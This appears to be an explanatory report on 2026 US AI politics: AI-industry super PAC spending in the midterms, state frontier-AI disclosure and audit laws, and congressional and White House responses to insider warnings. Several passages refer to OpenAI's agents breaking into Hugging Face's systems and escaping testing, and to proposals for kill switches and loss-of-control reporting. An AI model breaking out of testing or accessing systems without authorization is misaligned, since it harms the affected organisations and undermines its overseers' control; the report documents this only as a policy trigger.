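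Estimates of the final totals vary widely. Bloomberg gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, though the latter is the group's own figure. The Intercept's analysis of FEC records found only about half that combined total. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the analysis found $50.7 million in the primaries, and Arab48 adds about $8.5 million before the general election. The analysis was published on 29 October, so it missed the last days of the campaign, and it may also have left out advertisements about issues rather than candidates. By either count, the networks spent much less than Fairshake, at $166 million, or Elon Musk, at more than $445 million.

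### Why the advertisements rarely mentioned AI

Most of the ads could have come from any interest group. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes two paid for with AI money, one repeating Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, and the other commending an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so a super PAC that needs its candidate to win has reason to advertise on issues voters already care about. The winner will know who helped even if the advertisements don't mention AI. Fairshake took the same approach in 2024, when its affiliates' advertisements never mentioned crypto, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026).

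Public First talked about AI when it could link it to a popular issue. *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum) describes planned advertisements about protecting children online and keeping AI chips away from China. Leading the Future was vaguer, and its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned promoting American technology investment to beat China, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

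None of these advertisements argued openly that AI needs less regulation. The industry's consultants may have thought this message would lose votes. But neither network campaigned mainly on AI to win over voters, which suggests that both doubted the issue would sway them.

### New York's 12th district

The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He was running for Congress in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan, where the 23 June primary would in practice decide the seat. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* provides most of the figures.

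| Who spent the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Defeat Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | Elect Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (crypto executive Chris Larsen) | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and safety advocates) | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | Elect Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

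Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. NBC News noted that a Palantir co-founder had helped fund Leading the Future, and that Bores said he had quit over the company's ICE work. Another advertisement cited support Bores had received in 2022 from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto executive later convicted of fraud. It asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids", which assumes that voters want AI safety. Jobs and Democracy PAC responded that Bores had seen the dangers of unregulated AI while working as a computer engineer and had written a law to address them.

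Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so industry money alone doesn't explain Bores's loss. But Bloomberg's contribution and Leading the Future's spending totaled about $18 million, close to the $19 million that outside groups spent for Bores. The retiring congressman and the governor also endorsed Lasher.

Bores's chances improved after Leading the Future started attacking him. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put his chance of winning at 10% when the group entered the race in November 2025 and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national press coverage, much of it favorable. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May put the gap at four points or less. The spending on each side may have canceled out, or neither side's may have mattered much, and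 one race isn't enough evidence to tell which.

Leading the Future didn't get an ally in Congress either. Lasher supported a national moratorium on data center construction, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

The group may have cared more about frightening other politicians. Fairshake had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and his defeat helped give it a reputation for ending careers, though Brown returned to the Senate in 2026. If legislators quietly dropped bills because of Bores's defeat, election results wouldn't show it. But the attacks also mobilized the other side. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organizers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending.

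### Montana, California and North Carolina

The two main networks mostly avoided each other elsewhere. In Montana's 1st district, Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint, a Republican endorsed by Trump, against Al Olszewski. Olszewski lost the primary by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements for Flint. "There was no way as a grassroots person that I could compete," he told the Los Angeles Times. The advertisements alone are unlikely to explain such a large margin, and Trump's endorsement probably mattered too.

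Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the AI industry, then spent money against Flint, who lost to a Democrat in November. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* puts the group's spending on the race at more than $1 million. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* cites the same TechCrunch report but gives that figure for this race and another combined. Democrats made large gains nationwide on election day, so Flint might well have lost without that spending.

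The other race was in California, where Guardrails Alliance opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez and spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. The group says it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports.

Money may have made more difference in North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly survived a primary challenge from a progressive, Nida Allam. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), and even a small effect can decide a close primary. Foushee is also a useful ally for the network because she co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI.

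### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future says its approach worked. It backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, and 10 won.

These figures are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because a group can raise its win rate by backing likely winners. Suppose 40 of Leading the Future's candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40% chance. Even if its money had no effect, the network could expect about 41 wins (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2). These odds are hypothetical, but the network did back many strong favorites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* names Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both Trump-backed front-runners for Senate nominations in heavily Republican states.

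The riskier spending went badly. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

Public First's lower win rate doesn't prove that it spent its money badly. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party, and underdogs most need help.

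Both networks also spent little on competitive races in November, which received only 5% of their direct spending, according to The Intercept. It concluded that the industry had pulled back after seeing how unpopular data centers and AI had become. Leading the Future says it focused on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. Both explanations could be true. The primary usually decides the seat in a safe district, so a group that wanted influence would have had reason to spend on primaries even if AI had been popular.

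To estimate the effect of the spending, researchers would need forecasts made before the money arrived and a set of similar races that the groups ignored. Polling is weaker evidence. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, reported by Arab48, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI super PACs. But voters in a real campaign may not know that AI super PACs are paying, because they see names like "American Mission" that don't mention AI.

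### Does industry money buy weak rules?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and executives gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and argues that they did so to buy influence over policy. At the Newsweek webinar, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, summed up the industry's message as a request for rules that don't do too much.

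Leading the Future replies that it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Public First says this is a cover for fighting regulation altogether.

Not every politician Leading the Future helped has taken its side on AI regulation. The group spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Where politicians do share the group's views, it may have supported them because they already held those views. The group said it backed Representative Jay Obernolte because he was a "proven" champion of its agenda.

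Still, the network needs only 41 senators to block most bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation couldn't pass without 60 votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters than of AI money. Votes in the new Congress could test this. If the money matters, members who received help should oppose regulation more often than members of the same party with similar records and districts who received none.

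Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would hold back competitors, but the company says its concern is authentic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Both could be true, since a company can sincerely want a rule that also helps its business.

### Did rich donors manufacture the alarm?

Opponents of regulation argue that a small circle of wealthy donors created the fear of AI. They often point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, and some of the money behind DREAM NYC came from people linked to the movement. Innovation Council went further and prepared web pages that called worries about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs "hoaxes", then took them down, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January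 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

The public's unease about AI predates this election spending, which counts against the claim that the spending created it. In Pew's polling, concern had already reached its 2026 level by the summer of 2023, more than two years before Public First existed. Advertisements that avoid mentioning AI also can't have done much to frighten people about it. The backlash against data centers had little to do with the danger that worries these donors most.

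The charge is stronger as a claim about which fears get attention in Washington. Anthropic gave its $40 million partly to educate the public about AI, so it presumably meant the money to affect opinion. Donors may have helped make catastrophic risk prominent without creating the wider unease about AI.

In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) bases his case for binding rules on evidence that donors didn't invent. He cites the insiders' warnings and the reports on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of which OpenAI wrote itself.

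### What the filings can't tell us

FEC filings are good evidence of which super PACs spent money, how much and on whom. They are weaker evidence of who ultimately paid and, sometimes, of who received the money. In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations, hiding the firms that made their advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) puts the total at over $10 million.

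The sums also don't measure public support. A $25 million gift from one executive adds more to these totals than $10 each from two million people. Leading the Future would have raised about as much even if almost no Americans agreed with its donors.

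## What did public concern achieve in the states?

Public concern, mainly about children, artists and states' rights, helped the states keep their power to regulate AI. Its influence on state laws about frontier AI is harder to see. California, New York and Illinois all had such laws by December 2026, but their legislatures had passed them all before Jacob Coxon resigned, and the biggest AI companies supported several of them.

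### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter than any frontier law a state has passed since. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have made developers test models for safety before release and held developers accountable for potential harm, according to The Hill. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down completely.

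On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as easier access to biological weapons. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which had obtained changes to it, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

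Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. But on the same day he signed a law expanding the state's assessments of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024).

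The employees' letter is a fairly clear example of a warning that reached the decision-maker directly and failed. But Newsom also asked academics to advise him on frontier AI. Their draft report of March 2025, quoted in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), stressed transparency, outside auditing and "acting on policy windows", Kingdon's term. Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which relied on disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that he tailored it to win Newsom's support. Newsom's preferences therefore explain much of the difference between the two bills.

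### How Congress failed to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't follow fifty sets of rules and still stay ahead of China. The Senate's version made some federal broadband money conditional on states not regulating AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

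Catastrophic risk was a minor reason for the moratorium's defeat. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove it, represents Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She also wanted to protect children online. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing the power to protect their states' citizens, and 40 attorneys general from both parties warned about harms like deepfakes. But Dario Amodei argued that ten years was far too long to restrict the states when AI was advancing so quickly. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium, said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

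Blackburn's negotiations are the best evidence of which concerns mattered most. Two days before the vote, she agreed to a five-year moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but not laws on frontier models. She abandoned the deal a day later because she thought it still left children and artists exposed.

Also, not all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium opposed it. Its supporters expected to lose once Blackburn withdrew, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted with the majority.

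Republican leaders tried to add preemption to a defense bill later that year and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. He told them to exempt child safety laws, which suggests that the White House understood why it had lost in July, but he didn't ask them to exempt frontier AI laws.

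KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* describes state leaders' angry reaction. In Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), Newsom accused Trump and David Sacks of "running a con". He named children and older adults among the vulnerable people California was protecting.

The order didn't stop other states from regulating frontier AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. By November 2026 a House Democrat was rewriting a federal bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

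### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly disclosure laws. All three use SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training calculations and put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents (Governor of California, 2025). SB 53 and SB 315 protect some whistleblowers.

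California passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, to create a profession of outside AI auditors. The table gives the dates in the statutes and doesn't reflect Newsom's later order to speed up the work.

| Law | Signed | Who has duties | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | Frontier developers | Publish safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
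| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | Frontier developers | Similar to the RAISE Act, plus an annual outside audit | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | 9 September 2026 | A state agency and the verifiers it approves | Set criteria for outside verifiers; verifiers report annually on their methods | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
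| AB 1405 (California) | 9 September 2026 | AI auditors | Register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest | Registry due by January 2029 |

The three state disclosure laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm also cites projections that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

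The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A $3 million fine is 0.6% of $500 million, the lowest annual revenue at which the heavier duties apply. None of the five laws lets an official stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

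Illinois went furthest by requiring audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits check whether a company complies with the law, including by following its own framework, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak one. The auditor sees whatever materials are reasonably necessary, then describes any important failures to comply, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements. The attorney general can read the full report, while the public gets a summary.

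SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier to audit them before they build or operate AI in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer might still want an audit, because a court can treat it as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from the developer's AI. Verifiers may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

### How industry shaped the laws

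Audit requirements have been difficult to pass in California. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, reports that an earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. They also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care.

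Technology trade groups argued that it was too early for mandatory audits because the market for AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed standards and too few qualified people. Relying on the trade groups' own letter, the committee concluded that this lack of a framework was probably the main obstacle. Requiring audits before there are good auditors could produce cheap audits that mean little. Illinois faced the same shortage, and its legislators responded by giving companies until 2028.

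After California removed the audits from SB 53, Anthropic praised the law. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the law balanced public safety with continued innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). He also said federal standards remained essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul obtained changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought the text much closer to SB 53. The industry's super PAC still spent millions to defeat the act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

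SB 813 changed even more. It began in March 2025 as a bill to protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators first softened this into a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. They later removed the presumption and proposed a seven-member state commission to write AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that no seven people could have the expertise to do this across every industry. The final law has no commission, and a state agency only decides who is qualified to assess AI.

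AB 1405 took two attempts to become law. It passed the Assembly in June 2025 but stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The 2025 version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon afterwards. Legislators also delayed the registry by two years, from 2027 to 2029.

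### Who pressed for them?

The legislative records show little sign of public pressure, and what they do show mostly concerns other kinds of harm. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis notes that journalists or public outcry had often prompted audits of AI. It gives two examples, both of bias: an algorithm that rated Black defendants as more likely to reoffend and a Twitter tool that favored white faces when cropping photographs.

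An earlier analysis of AB 1405 claimed that "both the public and industry" increasingly wanted outside oversight. It cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. The survey may persuade legislators, but it is not evidence of what voters want.

Insider influence is easier to find, though it came from the top of a company. The 2026 analysis quotes at length an essay from that June in which Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and called for binding tests by qualified outsiders. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Legislators therefore had a chief executive's argument for a much stronger law than the one they passed. His support probably made outside assessment seem more practical, but it didn't persuade them to make it mandatory.

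The bills also had organized support. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813, and AI safety groups supported it. Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, wrote in support of both California bills. The laws therefore had supporters who would have pressed for them even if voters had paid no attention. Public opinion may still have mattered, since advocates can point to favorable polls in private meetings.

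In Illinois, SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to anintent (2026), citing NBC News. Those margins are consistent with nearly every legislator thinking regulation was popular and safe to support. But OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the bill, so legislators could vote for it without antagonizing either company. Although Illinois looks like the clearest success for public opinion, we can't tell from the votes whether public opinion could have passed the same law over the companies' opposition.

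A comparison with SB 1047 suggests that the companies' position mattered. OpenAI opposed that bill, and it failed despite support from more than 100 insiders. The comparison is imperfect because SB 1047 was stricter, the governors were different and public concern about AI had grown by 2026. OpenAI may have changed its approach because it expected regulation anyway and preferred a version it could accept. If so, public concern worked partly by changing what the company asked for.

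### A test of timing

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. The timing alone does not show that the resignation produced the laws. At least 22 elected leaders replied to Coxon's post within 24 hours, according to thinkbigpicture (2026), and the newsletter describes Newsom's announcement as part of a rush by ambitious Democrats to respond.

The dates of SB 813's passage make most of that story impossible:

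- 1 July: an Assembly committee considers the bill, which the Senate has already passed in an earlier form by 31 to 7.
- Mid-July: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face.
- 28 July: employees publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 30 August: the Assembly passes the bill by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate approves the final text by 37 to 0.
- 8 September: Coxon resigns. The bill reaches Newsom at 4 p.m.
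- 9 September: Newsom signs it.

Coxon's resignation can't have influenced votes that took place nine days earlier. The July events came before the final votes and could have influenced them. The Senate margin did grow, which fits rising alarm. But between early July and the final vote, legislators also removed the commission that would have written safety standards. This weakened the bill's safety provisions when alarm should have strengthened them, and a weaker bill is easier to vote for. The bill would probably have passed without the July warnings, since it had already won a vote of 31 to 7 before them.

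Coxon's resignation may have sped up the signing, but it is less likely to have decided whether Newsom signed at all, because the bill was mild and had passed by huge margins. Newsom had until 30 September to decide but signed SB 813 within about a day of receiving it. He could have moved quickly to take advantage of the news, or his staff could have scheduled the ceremony in advance. If he took weeks over most of the other bills that reached him that week, the speed would look more like a response to Coxon.

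Public concern probably did change how politicians presented the laws. When the legislature approved SB 813, its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called on California to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's potential risks (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). He repeated the complaint at the signing, but added, "Just this week we learned" that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The passage doesn't name Coxon, though his resignation was the week's most prominent AI warning. McNerney was using that warning to explain a law he had been working on for eighteen months.

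Similarly, neither Coxon's warning nor the Hugging Face break-in can explain the Illinois law. Governor JB Pritzker responded to Coxon by saying, "When AI researchers are whistleblowing, we need to listen," but he had signed the strictest frontier law in the country two months earlier, on 6 July, days before the break-in. Earlier warnings and the gradual rise in public unease could still explain the law, but gradual causes are much harder to test by comparing dates.

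### What changed after the warnings

The best candidate for an effect of the September warnings is an executive order that Newsom issued on 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned. He moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria forward by eight months, to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for key work on the auditor registry by 13 months, to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on whether the state should:

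- place independent verifiers inside frontier companies to carry out regular audits
- require outside verification of the safety documents that companies already publish
- require a kill switch and have outsiders test it regularly
- count a wider range of loss-of-control incidents as critical safety incidents

The last of these exposes a weakness in SB 53. One of the law's incident categories is loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face break-in harmed no one in either way. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom wanted the definition to cover incidents like it.

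The kill switch is a clearer change of position. Kuang (2026) observes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was reviving an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Public pressure may explain the change, since Newsom is a likely presidential candidate and has reason to care about voters' fears. Still, the Hugging Face incident could have changed his mind even without a public reaction. He also faced less political risk than in 2024. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, reports that frontier companies were already working towards kill switches and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the two bills he signed.

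The order didn't require companies to do anything new. Any kill switch mandate would need another law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign it.

Massachusetts may be a better test of public pressure, because the companies disagree about what the law should require. A bill in its Senate would have independent evaluators test the models themselves every four months, rather than just check whether companies follow their own rules. Anthropic supports the bill, but in September OpenAI supported only a narrower version. OpenAI also changed its position on California's bills that month, after the legislature had passed them. If Massachusetts adopts the stronger text while OpenAI still opposes it, that would be better evidence of public influence than any state frontier law so far.

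## What did Washington do after the warnings of September 2026?

Congress passed no law on frontier AI in the three months after Jacob Coxon resigned. Its members opened investigations and wrote stronger bills, and the White House got six technology chief executives to sign a voluntary accord. Coxon's warning probably explains why so many politicians spoke about AI in the second week of September, but several of the measures they called for predated it.

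### What was already under way

The federal government had started to intervene in frontier AI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Trump opposed AI regulation, but on 2 June he signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a power designed for trade, to make Anthropic take its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls the month's measures an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight.

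Congress also had a draft bill by then. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept the override. LawAI reports that Trahan said she was moved to support the bill by the announcement that Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. That announcement was a company's claim about what its model could already do, rather than an employee's forecast of what later models might do.

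Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, which would be strange if the bill were a response to a breach that began in a test. Even so, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the incident "the breach behind the bill", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the two events together.

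Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, their bill on the most capable models, on the same day. The bill grew out of the June draft, so the breach can't have been the original reason for it either, but the breach gave supporters a new argument. Erin Houchin, a Republican, said in a statement from Trahan's office that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of testing that week, and that incidents like this shouldn't stay secret.

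Two more proposals came shortly before Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September. In the same week, Lieu and fellow House Democrat Bill Foster met their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss creating a select committee on AI.

### The two weeks after Coxon's posts

At least 22 elected leaders replied to Coxon within a day, by one newsletter's count. Three days after Coxon's post, Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

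The busiest day was 9 September. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen urged talks with China on safety rules. Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risks the following week. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. They cited the Hugging Face incident as an example.

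Two senators also made formal inquiries that week, which take more work than statements like these. Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI's Sam Altman that a subcommittee he chaired was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent Altman questions about it. OpenAI had disclosed the attack seven weeks earlier. Coxon's posts may have prompted the senators to act that week, but so may the detailed reports on the attack published in late August.

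Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That may be true of most members of Congress, though William Saunders had warned senators in person two years earlier.

Congressional leaders moved much more slowly. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, planned to use some of the chamber's last four days before a six-week recess for a narrow bill on data centers. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, on a bill about catastrophic risks, but told reporters he didn't know if it would get "any traction". Roll Call reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned.

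Some senators tried to bypass their leaders. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September for a kill switch that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold that a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably after them too.

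The House left to campaign without sending the president a frontier AI bill. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In July, a House committee had approved eleven bills carrying most of his and Trahan's June package, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Those bills covered research and training more than safety. The FRONTIER Act was in a different committee, and Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing in November.

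### The case against haste

Johnson's main argument was about China. On 13 September he told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, the United States would lose the race to China, which would threaten every American. Two days later he said that companies worried about the pace could slow down voluntarily, but that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium.

This is a strong argument against a pause that binds only American companies. If Chinese developers carried on, they could catch up, and their systems might be no safer. The argument is much weaker against rules that take little time to follow. A company can keep a working off switch or report an incident without delaying the training of its next model. A review like the one in Trump's own order could delay a release by up to 30 days. Johnson didn't explain how such rules would make the United States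 lose the race.

The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with the argument. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped yet, according to Lau and colleagues. Someone who thinks a small lead over China is vital has at least as much reason to worry about these sales as about safety tests.

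Trump argued on 14 September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June without a new law, which supports his claim. Lieu drew the opposite lesson from that episode. He wrote that the government had improvised with a trade rule, with no defined level of risk and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His argument is probably the best reply to the warnings about haste, because refusing to pass a law in advance makes hasty decisions more likely when something goes wrong.

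Trump also called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz still called the subject "scary stuff" on television that week, and worked with Klobuchar on the testing bill.

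Other Republicans opposed acting quickly but did not dismiss the danger. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. Moran called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" even though he had co-sponsored the kill switch bill.

The wording of some bills suggests they had a point. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders-Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's models had already got into Hugging Face's systems. Depending on how many criteria a model must meet, the ban could apply to existing models, which most people wouldn't call superintelligent. Congress could clarify the definition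 in a few weeks of hearings.

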